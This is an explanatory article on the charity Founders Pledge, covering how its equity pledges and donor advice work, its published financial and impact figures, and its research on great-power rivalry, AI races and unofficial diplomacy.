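# Founders Pledge: entrepreneur philanthropy and its AI risk research

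## How the pledge, the advice and the research work

Founders Pledge is a London charity that invites people who start or invest in technology companies to promise part of their wealth to good causes. Many members sign years before they have the money, and pay when their shares turn into cash. The charity's staff advise members on where to give. Joining is free. Founders Pledge's *Empowering entrepreneurs to do immense good* reports more than 2,300 members from over 50 countries in October 2026, with $13.6 billion pledged and $2 billion moved to the charitable sector.

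The British charity controls two sister non-profits, one in the United States and one in Germany, according to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). Donors and foundations cover the running costs, and the organisation takes no cut of what members give. Nearly everything known about how Founders Pledge works comes from the organisation itself. Its descriptions are good evidence of the terms it offers and the method its staff intend to follow, but poor evidence of how often members pay or how often the researchers are right.

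### Origins and leadership

David Goldberg, the founder, studied politics in Los Angeles and international relations at Cambridge, and planned to become an academic who shaped security policy. He gave that up after a year because he expected it to have little practical effect. In 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015), he also lists working in finance, starting and selling a business in Europe, and a chain of Segway dealerships. He then joined Founders Forum For Good, which gave grants to people starting socially useful businesses. The results disappointed him because new businesses face many obstacles besides a shortage of early money. He decided instead to ask technology founders, who were likely to make money anyway, for a share of what they made.

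Founders Pledge's *A committed community* describes conversations with founders who wanted to give but lacked the time, resources and guidance to do it well. The charity launched in 2015 out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs.

Founders Pledge's approach to giving owes a great deal to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how money or time can do the most good. Goldberg knew the idea from a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. In 2015 he invited William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, to speak at a Founders Forum event, and the two talked late into the night. That November, Goldberg told 80,000 Hours that he expected at least a third of the money pledged so far to reach charities aligned with effective altruism, compared with less than a tenth if the donors had never met Founders Pledge. This was a founder's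 guess made eight months in, when only five members had had an exit, the event (usually a company sale or stock market listing) at which a founder turns shares into money. Two of the five planned to give to such charities.

In September 2016, Y Combinator, the Californian firm that funds and trains start-ups, gave Founders Pledge access to a larger pool of founders. Sam Altman, then Y Combinator's president and now head of OpenAI, recommended the pledge in *YC and Founders Pledge* (Altman, 2016) to founders who had been asking how to donate equity. He counted more than 500 signatories, including people from the AI company DeepMind and from over ten Y Combinator companies. Talks.cam's *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*, the notice for a Cambridge talk by Goldberg, calls the arrangement a partnership. Altman's post reads more like a referral, with Founders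 Pledge doing all the work after founders sign.

Goldberg ran the organisation until January 2026, when Charlotte Monico became chief executive and he took the title of founder and president. Monico had been chief operating officer for six years and a member since 2018. Goldberg told members in Founders Pledge's *Change and Continuity* that little would change for them, and that he would spend his time on partnerships, new strategies and Pledge Ventures, a venture capital fund that gives part of its profits to the charity.

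### The pledge, step by step

Founders and investors pledge a percentage of what they will personally receive for their shares. The minimum was 2% in 2015 and is now 5%. The average is over 10%, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, and some serial entrepreneurs pledge everything. Members can also choose a "progressive" pledge, in which the percentage rises once the proceeds pass a threshold. People who are already rich can pledge a fixed sum instead. Hoble estimates in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge* that signing takes two minutes. It needs no approval from a company's board or investors, because the pledge covers only the member's own proceeds.

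The 2015 interview introduced the pledges as "legally binding", and the organisation's profile on a recruitment site, CharityJob's *About Founders Pledge*, says every member makes "a legally binding pledge". The current FAQ doesn't use that phrase and describes "a personal commitment". Under either wording, the obligation begins only if the member makes money from the shares, and the pledge is void if the company fails or the exit never comes. The pledge fixes a percentage but no recipient, so a member can be bound to give without owing anything to any particular charity, including Founders Pledge.

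The trustees' bookkeeping fits that reading. Founders Pledge explains in its accounts that they record a pledge as income only when money arrives, since a member may decide to send it through a private foundation or another charity. The FAQ contains no deadline for payment and no penalty for failing to pay, and Hoble, who runs member recruitment, assures founders that they need not give a cent "until you're ready". The everyday pressure to pay seems to be social, whatever a court might make of the signed document, and Founders Pledge offers itself to members as an "accountability partner". The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised far more, 80% of their stakes. However, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's stock market filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

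Payment is due at an exit, which can take several forms. Goldberg described them to Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a large grant-making organisation that had given Founders Pledge a grant the year before. According to the published notes, *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017), the founder gets cash or sellable shares at once in a full exit, and sells only some of the holding in a partial exit. In a structured exit, a buyer takes the whole company but pays part of the price over several years. On average, an exit comes about seven years after a start-up's first big funding round.

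An invented example shows how the sums work. Leila owns 20% of a company that investors value at £20 million, and she pledges 10%. Founders Pledge's formula in 2017 was company valuation × shareholding × percentage pledged, so her promise enters the books at

£20 million × 0.20 × 0.10 = £400,000.

Six years later, new investors have diluted her holding to 12%, and a buyer pays £50 million for the company. Leila receives £6 million and, ignoring tax, should give £600,000. If the buyer holds back half the price for three years, half of her donation is delayed too. If she had signed a progressive pledge of 10% on the first £5 million and 50% above it, she would owe £500,000 plus £500,000, or £1 million. If the company had collapsed in year four, she would owe nothing, although the total of pledges would have included her £400,000 until then.

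Tax can considerably change what a donation costs a founder. In a planning guide from about 2021, Founders Pledge described a hypothetical Californian founder who expects $50 million from a sale and wants to give $5 million. If she gives cash, the donation costs her about half its face value after tax relief. If she gives shares before the sale, she pays no capital gains tax on them and can deduct their market value from her income, which reduces the cost to about $600,000. Founders Pledge uses the example to argue for bigger pledges, since she could give away $16 million at a real cost of $5 million. The figures depend heavily on her circumstances and US tax rules.

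Members may support any non-profit anywhere, including one they set up themselves. Some donations to advocacy groups count toward the pledge, but gifts to parties, candidates and political action committees do not. Investments made for personal profit don't count either, even if the company does worthy work.

Many members give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity. The donor pays in irrevocably, usually gets the tax relief straight away, and proposes grants later. Founders Pledge runs such funds in Britain, the United States and Germany. British and American members can pay a monthly fee for a Premium account, which lets them invest the balance. It also gives them a discount on fees when they support a high-impact funding opportunity, which is a charity or project that the research team has evaluated and recommends. A Core account has no monthly fee. Its balance sits in low-risk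 money market funds, and any gain or loss goes to Founders Pledge's own operating budget.

Grants from Founders Pledge's donor-advised funds must satisfy a policy against harmful work, and trustees or senior staff approve each one. Members therefore have less freedom than the FAQ's offer of "complete control over where your donations go" suggests. In Founders Pledge's accounts, a payment into the fund counts as fulfilling the pledge, so a member can keep the promise in full years before any working charity receives the money.

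### Advice after an exit

In 2017 the advice followed a set routine. After an exit, the member had a call with an account manager and the research director, who asked about the member's ethical outlook, interests and limits on where the money could go. Six to eight weeks later, staff sent tailored recommendations, drawn partly from their own research and partly from other evaluators such as GiveWell, which specialises in global health. The member decided after a second conversation. Founders Pledge had two full-time researchers at the time, so it had to rely on outside work. This description comes from Goldberg, who gave it to a funder, and the actual process may have been less orderly.

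The current advisory service has no fixed timetable. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropic advising* compares it to a family office, the private staff who run a wealthy family's affairs. Advisors take members through exercises meant to clarify their values, teach the principles of effective giving to those who want to learn them, and help members plan a single donation or several years of giving. They then build a portfolio of grants from the research team's recommendations. Members can delegate much of this or involve a spouse or an existing adviser. A separate partnership programme is for the very richest donors, who work out research questions with staff.

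Founders Pledge is open that its advice isn't neutral. Its advisors "constructively challenge" members' biases, and its trustees define the charity's key output as additional money for the opportunities it recommends. If a founder would have given the same amount anyway, Founders Pledge adds something only by improving the choice of where to give. Julien Lemoine, a member from the software company Algolia, says in a testimonial that he would have given the same amount without Founders Pledge but achieved much less. Founders Pledge chose that testimonial, and Lemoine can only guess at what he would have done otherwise.

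### How the research team chooses

The researchers start with problems and consider charities late in the process. In Founders Pledge's *Our methodology*, they compare problems on scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale, or importance, is how many lives a problem affects and how badly. Tractability is whether there are proven or at least plausible ways to make progress. Neglectedness is how little money the problem already gets. It matters because donations have diminishing returns, since early donors tend to fund the best projects and leave weaker ones for later donors.

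*Our approach to charity* illustrates Founders Pledge's criteria with two comparisons. The chance that an asteroid or comet threatens civilisation this century is about one in a million, at least a thousand times lower than the risk from climate change or engineered pandemics, so asteroid defence ranks lower on scale. Mental illness causes twice the disease burden of HIV but receives a fiftieth of the development aid, so it ranks higher on neglectedness. The team works on climate change even though the cause attracts plenty of money, because it thinks other funders spend much of that money in the wrong places.

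Researchers next choose solutions, and only then list organisations that carry them out. They score these organisations on track record, team, room for more funding, future projects, evidence of cost-effectiveness and any due diligence concerns. They study a shortlist of three to ten more closely, spending about 20 days on each organisation they end up recommending.

This work makes sense only if charities differ enormously in effectiveness. Founders Pledge often says the best are 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as effective as the rest. The evidence is strongest for the lower figures. Data on health programmes in poor countries show that the most cost-effective are more than twenty times as cost-effective as the least, a gap that would be enough to justify a lot of searching. The thousandfold figure comes from a comparison of education programmes, and the researchers concede that the gap shrinks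 after adjusting for noisy data and differences between places.

The team judges an organisation by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between the world with its work and the world without it. Randomised trials can measure this for bed nets or vaccines, because the control group shows what happens without them. Researchers then consider what the next donation would achieve, since a charity with a good record and plenty of money may have no use for more. Policy work is much harder to judge, because many groups push for the same law and a successful campaign often brings forward a change that would have come later anyway.

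For the largest risks, the team mostly doesn't try to estimate cost-effectiveness, which Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* calls "practically impossible" in such cases. Instead, one researcher builds a case for a grant, roughly as a lawyer would, and colleagues and outsiders try to refute it. The team says it recommends only grants with "watertight" cases. Since many of these grants will fail, "watertight" can only mean that the argument for making the grant has withstood criticism.

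Founders Pledge accepts this and calls it "hits-based giving", a term Open Philanthropy set out in a 2016 essay that said it was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure. The model is venture capital, in which a few huge successes pay for many losses. The favourite historical example is the contraceptive pill. Governments and drug companies were too cautious to fund the early research, and one philanthropist, Katherine McCormick, paid for it.

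Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the reasoning with two grants. One grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. Another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the second grant, that is 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first. If the second grant could prevent 8,000 deaths instead, its expected value would be 800, higher than the first grant's, even though it would still have a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

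Founders Pledge works a less extreme case, with $1,000 to spend on one of two imaginary charities:

- Charity A has a 50% chance of saving two lives, a 40% chance of saving five and a 10% chance of saving none: (0.5 × 2) + (0.4 × 5) = 3.
- Charity B has a 30% chance of saving ten lives, a 20% chance of saving five and a 50% chance of saving none: (0.3 × 10) + (0.2 × 5) = 4.

It prefers B, even though B is five times as likely to save nobody. It argues that it makes many such decisions, so its average result should tend to be close to the expected value. If ten independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, there is about a 35% chance that all of them fail. With fifty such grants, that chance falls to about 0.5%.

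But the probabilities have to be roughly right. If the true chance in the 8,000-death gamble is 2%, its expected value falls to 160, and the safe grant is three times as good. The researchers acknowledge that the expected value of a policy campaign changes by a factor of 1,000 depending on whether its chance of success is 1% or 0.001%. To address this, they attach numbers to their predictions about recommended charities and check them afterwards. That should work for predictions about next year's fundraising, but it can do much less for estimates of a tiny chance of averting a catastrophe, because nobody will ever see enough cases to score the forecaster.

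Founders Pledge makes hundreds of bets, but a member who has had one exit and made three grants may well have backed only failures. Founders Pledge's Climate Fund, Global Health and Development Fund and Global Catastrophic Risks Fund reduce that risk by pooling many people's gifts and spreading them over many grants. According to the EA Forum's entry on the organisation, its Patient Philanthropy Fund by default invests what it receives, perhaps for centuries, until its managers find an unusually good opportunity.

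## What the financial figures show

Money in a donor-advised fund or a pooled fund can wait years for a grant, so the size of Founders Pledge's record depends on where one stops counting. The organisation publishes four totals:

- Pledged is the estimated value of members' promises. It reached $1 billion in November 2017, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact summary* (2025). By March 2025 Founders Pledge put it at $10.9 billion from 2,045 members, and by October 2026 at $13.6 billion.
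- Money moved is what members have put into the charitable sector, including money still in their accounts. The total was $839 million at the end of 2022 in Founders Pledge's *2022 Impact Report*, $1.4 billion in March 2025 in Founders Pledge's *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), and $2 billion in October 2026.
- Granted to charities and funds leaves out money that is still waiting. This was $284 million at the end of 2022 and $988 million in April 2025, the most recent all-time total, from Founders Pledge's *Our impact* (2025).
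- Granted to recommended charities counts only high-impact funding opportunities. It rose from $66 million at the end of 2022 to some $493 million in March 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Impact Summary* (2026).

The yearly figures below come from those reports, the accounts for 2022 and 2024, and Founders Pledge's *2023 Impact Report*. The figure for new pledges in 2023 comes from its *Support our mission*. The 2025 figure for money moved is an estimate, calculated below from a ratio that Founders Pledge publishes. A dash marks a missing figure.

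| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pledges | $1.26 billion | $502 million | $549 million | – |
| Money moved | – | $168 million | $238 million | about $361 million |
| Granted to charities | $66 million | – | $222 million | $298 million |
| Granted to recommended charities | $26 million | $84 million | $143 million | $196 million |

For recommended charities, the yearly figures fit the reported total. Adding three years of grants to the $66 million from before 2023 gives $489 million, very close to the reported $493 million. The figures for money moved also fit fairly well: the same calculation gives $1.6 billion at the end of 2025, and Founders Pledge reported over $1.7 billion three months later.

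The annual grant figures don't add up to the published total. Grants were $284 million before 2023, about $125 million in the 2023 accounts and $222 million in 2024, or roughly $630 million altogether, but the total published in April 2025 was $988 million. Grants made in the first four months of 2025 can't explain the difference, because grants for the whole year came to only $298 million. Founders Pledge's *A year of milestones* mentions that in 2024 members became able to log direct donations. If they added a batch of older gifts that way, it could explain the jump, but this is a guess.

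Goldberg's announcement in January 2026 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. He wrote that the community had "granted more than $2B to the charitable sector", and *5 Moments of Progress We're Proud Of* (2025), published by Founders Pledge, also puts members' donations at over $2 billion. Two months after the announcement, the organisation reported that it had moved over $1.7 billion. Grants were lower still, and could not have passed $1.3 billion by the end of 2025 even if all of the $298 million for that year came after April. Goldberg may have rounded up, or included gifts that members made elsewhere. Founders Pledge has published nothing that explains the difference, and the $1.7 billion figure is safer because it fits the yearly reports.

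The filed accounts are firmer evidence. The Charity Commission's online summary of the charity's filings, *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd*, shows grants rising from £6.2 million in 2020 to £148.9 million in 2024. Independent auditors approved the 2024 accounts, but their opinion does not cover the "money moved" figure in the trustees' accompanying report, which they read only for consistency.

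At the exchange rate the trustees use, £148.9 million is about $190 million, less than the $222 million Founders Pledge announced for that year. Gifts that members sent straight to charities could explain why the figure is lower. In 2024, the group received £243 million in donations, about $311 million, well above the $238 million it reported as moved. The trustees credit the growth in income to their partnerships with very rich donors. But Founders Pledge also brought all its donor-advised funds in-house that year, so some of the income may be older money transferred from outside providers.

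Much of the money was still unspent at the end of the year. *Founders Pledge Inc*, a copy of the American arm's tax filings published by the news organisation ProPublica, shows revenue of $144.6 million and expenses of $34.6 million in 2024. The arm's net assets rose from $6.7 million to $116.2 million. Money recorded as granted may also be granted again, since some recipients are themselves grantmakers. In 2024, for example, the group granted £5 million to Open Philanthropy's advisory company.

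### Why pledges exceed payments

The $2 billion moved equals about 15% of the $13.6 billion pledged. Most of the rest is outstanding because members have not yet sold their shares, not because they have broken their pledges, and some of the companies will fail before a sale. In the 2022 accounts, Founders Pledge warned that high interest rates were hurting technology valuations and leaving members with less cash. Two years later, the trustees reported that many members were still short of cash.

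A few large holdings can also change the total substantially. The 80 people who joined in 2022 pledged an average of almost $16 million each, compared with about $4 million each for the 130 who joined in 2024. Between March and April 2025, the published total rose from $10.9 billion to more than $11.5 billion, the figure in Founders Pledge's *Our story* (2025), although membership rose only from 2,045 to "over 2,050". The increase must have come from a very large new pledge, higher valuations of old ones, or a change in how staff count pledges.

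These figures don't show how many members default. Working that out would require knowing how much members owe from exits that have already happened, and how much of it they have paid. Payments of $2 billion would be 80% of the amount owed if $2.5 billion had fallen due, but only a third if $6 billion had, and the published totals are consistent with both. Money moved is also an imprecise measure of what members have paid, because it appears to include gifts from people who never signed a pledge. The Climate Fund alone received $40 million from a non-member in 2024.

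### The $31.10 ratio

Founders Pledge tells prospective donors that every $1 given to it in 2025 helped to move $31.10 to the charitable sector, including $16.90 to recommended charities. The arithmetic is simple. Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* puts operating expenses for 2025 at $11.6 million, before the final audit, and

$196 million ÷ $11.6 million = $16.90.

That matches the published ratio for recommended charities. Multiplying the same expenses by $31.10 gives about $361 million moved. The 2024 ratio of $26 is also consistent with the filed accounts, which show support costs of £7.1 million, or about $9.1 million. The 2023 ratio is slightly higher than the figures imply. Founders Pledge's *Operating model* gives $22 moved for each $1, but dividing $168 million by that year's operating costs of $8.2 million gives $20.50.

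The ratio compares all the money that members gave with the cost of running the organisation. Founders Pledge's counterfactual impact would be the part of that money members would otherwise have kept or given to something worse. If Founders Pledge caused half of the giving in 2025, each $1 of costs produced about $15.55 in extra donations. If it caused a tenth, each $1 produced about $3.10. Counting only donations to recommended charities, the same assumptions give $8.45 and $1.69.

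Those are still good returns. Founders Pledge would generate as much in extra donations as it spends even if it caused only 3.2% of the giving, or 5.9% if only gifts to recommended charities count. But a donor who could give directly to an excellent charity should want more than break-even, and a return of $1.69 leaves little margin for error.

Nobody has published the share of giving that would not have happened without Founders Pledge. The closest thing to an estimate is Goldberg's 2015 guess that at least a third of pledged money would go to giving aligned with effective altruism, compared with less than a tenth without Founders Pledge. On those numbers, at least 70% of such giving would be additional, and the $16.90 figure would fall to about $11.80. A guess made that early is weak evidence about the much larger and more varied membership of 2025.

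Founders Pledge makes no adjustments to its headline ratio, as the division shows. This is odd, because its research team published a guide in 2023 to the discounts it uses when evaluating other charities. Giving What We Can, whose members typically pledge 10% of their income, is more cautious. Its *2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* starts from an average of $100,000 in lifetime donations per pledger, then discounts for delay, for gifts to less effective charities, and for money people would have given anyway.

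Timing also distorts the ratio. Staff may spend years courting a founder before the exit, so the ratio for any one year depends partly on how good that year was for company sales. The ratio is also an average, which may differ from the effect of an extra dollar. At the end of 2024, the group had enough unrestricted cash for 19 months of operations, so another $1 might have added to its reserves without moving any extra money for some time.

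Goldberg wrote in the ten-year report that efficiency "has only increased over time", and gave an all-time ratio of $35 per $1. But if the ratios for 2023 and 2024 were $22 and $26, some earlier years must have been above $35. His claim is better supported for money going to recommended charities. In Founders Pledge's *An ambitious future*, Monico recalls that this money roughly equalled operating costs in 2019. It rose to $11 per $1 of operating costs by 2023 and $16 by 2024.

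### How much giving follows the research

In 2024, $143 million of the $222 million granted, or 64%, went to recommended charities. The comparable share was 39% in 2022 and 66% in 2025. If the two 2024 figures count the same donors, most of the money now goes to charities the researchers recommend. But the figures may cover different donors, because the trustees include gifts from the general public in the $143 million and the website doesn't define the $222 million. The $143 million is 60% of the $238 million moved.

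The 2023 figures show why these totals should not be mixed. Founders Pledge's *High-impact giving* says that 53% of the money members donated that year went to recommendations, but dividing the published $84 million by the published $168 million gives 50%. The $168 million also includes money that members had paid into their accounts but not yet granted, so recommendations must have received a higher share of actual grants if most of those grants came from that year's money.

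A small group of very rich donors gave much of the money that went to recommended charities in 2024. Donors in the Philanthropy Partnerships programme, which Founders Pledge aims at people planning to give at least $5 million a year, granted $89 million that year, including $85 million to recommended charities. If the 2024 totals for all grants and for grants to recommended charities both include this money, other donors gave $58 million of their $133 million, or 44%, to recommended charities.

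Partners help choose the research questions, so recommendations may reflect donors' interests as well as influence them. In an EA Forum introduction to a post by Hannah Yang, the team's communications lead, a staff member rejected the broader suggestion that members' interests drive the research. The partnership figures can't resolve this because they show where the money went, but not who first suggested giving it there. The 2022 report covers the influence of advice more directly. It states that advisers helped 136 members that year, and that these members followed 60% of the advisers' recommendations and gave more than $21 million to recommended charities as a result.

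Members who care about catastrophic risks seem to follow the research less. According to Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks*, the community granted $30.3 million to charities working on these risks in 2023, including $9.2 million (30%) to recommended ones. Outside donors also funded $5.5 million of grants that staff had found and evaluated. If neither the $30.3 million nor the $9.2 million includes that money, adding it to both raises the share to 41%.

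Some of the other money appears to have gone to AI safety. The accounts show that in 2023 the group granted £7.9 million to five AI safety organisations: the Alignment Research Center, the Cooperative AI Foundation, FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. That is about $9.8 million, more than the combined total received by all recommended global risk charities, so at least some of it went to organisations the research team had not recommended. Many of the donors behind these grants probably already had firm views about AI and used Founders Pledge mainly to process their grants.

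### Who pays the running costs

Staff pay made up three quarters of the £7.1 million in support costs in 2024, when the group had an average of 55 employees. Members covered 60% of operating expenses in 2022. In 2024, they provided over 53% of fundraising income according to the trustees' accounts, but funded "over 30%" of operating expenses according to the website. The difference between income and expenses can't explain the gap, because unrestricted donations (£7.0 million) and spending (£7.3 million) were almost equal. The accounts are the better source because the trustees signed them after the year's books had closed.

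The main member donors belong to a group called the Foundry. In 2025 it included five of the seven British trustees listed in the 2024 accounts, so several of the people who oversee the charity also help fund it.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been a steady outside funder of Founders Pledge since the early years. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)* records a $1.5 million grant in December 2020, after an initial grant of about $1 million and a further $5.2 million over three years from 2018. The 2020 grant was part of Open Philanthropy's work to grow the effective altruism community. Its *Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)* records a further $2.25 million over two years, equal to about 14% of operating costs in 2023.

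Google appears without an amount among the corporate partners and foundations for 2025, alongside the Swiss bank Pictet and the UBS Optimus Foundation. In the 2023 list, Google was an "in-kind" partner, which suggests it gave services instead of cash. Pledge Ventures, the affiliated investment fund, is meant to pass on 85% of its carried interest, the share of profits that fund managers normally keep. Founders Pledge's *Pledge Ventures* reports a first donation of $150,000 in December 2023.

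Bank interest brought in £957,000 of unrestricted income in 2024, equal to 13% of running costs, up from £62,000 the year before. Unrestricted funds rose from £10.7 million to £17.2 million over 2024, but most of the increase came from moving £5.3 million out of restricted funds, which the trustees describe as a realignment with donor-advised fund balances. The trustees also warn that a sudden loss of support could hurt both operations and grants. Non-members provided 47% of operating income in 2024, and a small number of donors provided most of the money for recommended charities.

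## What the research on great-power conflict and advanced AI argues

Since most of the money now seems to go where the researchers recommend, a lot depends on whether they are right. They can't run controlled trials on world wars, so they base their case on great-power conflict and AI on history, academic studies, interviews with practitioners, and their own probability estimates for events that have never happened. This kind of work can show that a danger is plausible and which assumptions matter most, but not that a particular grant reduces the danger.

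### Rivalry as a cause of other risks

Stephen Clare had written Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* by 2022. He counts the United States, China, Russia and probably India as this century's great powers, meaning states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. He calls conflict between them a "risk factor" because it raises the likelihood of other disasters, including human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation.

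Clare estimates the chance of a major war, one on the scale of the Second World War or larger, by combining three models:

- In modern history there have been roughly two such wars per century.
- A war of some size starts about every two years, and deaths follow a Pareto distribution, in which most wars are fairly small and a few are thousands of times deadlier than the average.
- The risk has been considerably lower since 1945 than it was before.

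He weights each model by how much he believes it, and arrives at about a one-in-three chance over the next 100 years.

That answer depends heavily on the weight given to each model. If major wars still broke out at random twice a century, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e⁻² ≈ 86%. For the overall figure to be 33%, Clare can have given that model at most about 39% of the weight, even if the other two implied no risk. The Pareto model's result is just as sensitive to the assumed chance that a war becomes a major one. With 50 wars in a century, a 0.8% chance for each war gives 1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%, but a 0.4% chance gives 18%. There have been too few enormous wars to distinguish between those two rates.

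Clare then traces five routes from great-power tension to a global catastrophe: failure to cooperate on shared problems, a technological disaster, nuclear war, a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. The first two could happen without any fighting. He estimates the probability of each step along each route and finds that most of the risk comes from failed cooperation and from new technologies such as advanced AI. Because these probabilities are multiplied together, overestimating each of four steps by half would make the result about five times too high. He checked his model against the few other estimates, but those involve a lot of guesswork too.

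Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* covers the technological part of the problem. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, co-published it sometime between 2022 and mid-2024. Most work on global catastrophic risks, which could kill hundreds of millions of people or more, deals with one danger at a time, such as pandemics or AI accidents. The report identifies competition between great powers as a "root driver" of several of these dangers. Rival governments race for military superiority, suspect the worst of each other and build secretive bureaucracies. If this rivalry makes many dangers worse at once, reducing it should reduce them all.

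The report groups seven effects of competition under three pathways: war, accidents and proliferation. Hannah Yang's *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI* (Founders Pledge, October 2024) has examples that fit each pathway. Autonomous weapons could speed up fighting until leaders have little time to stop it escalating. A cautious country that thinks its rival is about to deploy a powerful AI system may skip its own safety tests. AI tools for designing biological agents could reach terrorists while governments hostile to each other fail to cooperate against the threat.

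Countries can also race against a threat that barely exists. Yang cites the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when American experts feared that the Soviet Union had a large stockpile of intercontinental missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet stockpile at only four missiles when the race began, compared with about forty American ones. After President Nixon renounced biological weapons, the Soviet Union expanded its own programme, partly because officials thought the announcement was a trick. The evidence for their motives comes from defectors such as Ken Alibek, who had worked in the programme.

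Founders Pledge is very uncertain about how large the seven effects are and, in some cases, about whether competition makes the risk worse or better. For example, competition could speed up defensive technologies that make war less destructive. Founders Pledge still expects more intense rivalry to raise the risk along most of the pathways.

More recent work doesn't settle whether faster AI competition makes a great-power war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) supports the worry. It argues that shifts in power have long been a cause of war, that a race would encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, and that humanity could lose control of AI altogether. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves the question open. The United States and China are existing rivals, and arms races between existing rivals are associated with a markedly higher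 probability of war. But arms races don't reliably cause wars, and the defence analyst Paul Scharre argues that AI competition isn't an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and military spending on it is still modest.

Even if rivalry is as dangerous as Founders Pledge thinks, philanthropists may be unable to do much about it. The report calls tractability its biggest concern, since states and many people inside them have strong reasons to compete. Its modest suggestions are better threat assessment, limits on proliferation, and research on safety culture in government. *The IAEA Solution*, a game-theoretic paper, identifies one kind of deal that could hold without outside enforcement. The country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the prize for winning is large, though, the deal works only if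 the gap between the two countries falls within a certain range.

### How unofficial talks are supposed to help

Clare's most promising option for donors was Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival countries. Track 1 is official diplomacy, and "Track 1.5" talks include some serving officials. Christian Ruhl, who leads Founders Pledge's work on catastrophic risks, thought supporters of these talks were too vague about how "building trust" changes what a state does. For Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* (mid-2024), he reviewed the history and interviewed organisers, participants and policymakers. It aims to explain how talks could work, and Ruhl says it doesn't make a definitive case that they do.

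The process starts with what political scientists call the security dilemma. One state arms itself because it feels unsafe, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted a fight. Talks can interrupt this if they correct what each government believes about the other. Participants go home and brief officials, who compare what they hear with evidence such as satellite images or purchases of computer chips. Talks can be informative even when participants aren't honest, because the Americans still learn from seeing a Chinese delegation ignore its own AI safety expert.

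Experts can also do some of the diplomats' work. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union objected to American plans for inspectors who could tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences, East–West meetings that began in 1957, suggested "black box" seismic detectors instead. The two governments never used the detectors, but the idea helped restart the talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Officials can test a risky proposal through unofficial delegates, and unofficial talks can continue when a new president ends the official ones. Some participants later join governments that have few experts on both AI and China.

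Dialogues can also carry warnings in a crisis. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker told Ruhl that the Chinese first raised this fear in unofficial dialogues, and that word of it reached defence leaders, who telephoned their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is the paper's best recent example, but the part about the dialogues comes from one anonymous interview.

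Ruhl puts most faith in a less dramatic effect, getting busy governments to pay attention to a danger they have overlooked. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000 and can put the same issue before influential people in two countries. That is especially useful in China, where foreign donors can't easily pay for ordinary policy advocacy.

He advises funders to ask whether a proposal's subject is important, whether the organisers can attract influential people, and whether they have a plan for getting ideas to officials afterwards. He wouldn't fund talks with no connection to policymaking. He defends paying for good hotels and business-class flights, because senior people may not come without them, and for evening drinks, because they tend to speak more freely afterwards. He also favours funding for several years, so that the same people keep meeting.

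The talks carry risks. One interviewee said some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Delegates may exaggerate their country's military capabilities, and clumsy organisers can get in the way of official negotiations. During the Cold War, the KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace groups and placed agents in them. Ruhl wants organisers to warn participants beforehand, question them afterwards, demand evidence for technical claims and keep their governments informed.

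Better information about a rival may not always make a race less dangerous. Yang argues that more information is generally better, because a country that knows little about its rival will plan for the worst. That reasoning holds when the truth is reassuring, but if two countries learn that they are almost level, each may drop its precautions to get ahead.

There is little statistical evidence that unofficial talks work. Many organisers cite psychological research on contact between groups, including a 2006 meta-analysis that found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, which means contact accounts for less than 5% of the variation in prejudice. Ruhl doesn't rely on this research, since states may be in conflict for reasons that have nothing to do with prejudice. He cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, in which official efforts were 1.2 times as effective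 when unofficial ones accompanied them, but calls this weak evidence. Governments that already want a settlement are probably more willing to let their experts meet, so they might have reached an agreement without the talks.

### What Pugwash shows

The best-known claimed success is that Pugwash helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had come to believe that such defences were dangerous because a country facing a missile shield would build more warheads to overwhelm it. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its shield would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

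Pugwash deserves the credit only if the Americans persuaded Soviet scientists, those scientists persuaded their leaders, and the leaders needed persuading. The evidence for each of these claims is weaker than for the one before.

There is good evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. The scientists also had access to the Soviet leadership, which learned of a 1967 argument within the delegation. Very little evidence survives of what anyone told the leaders.

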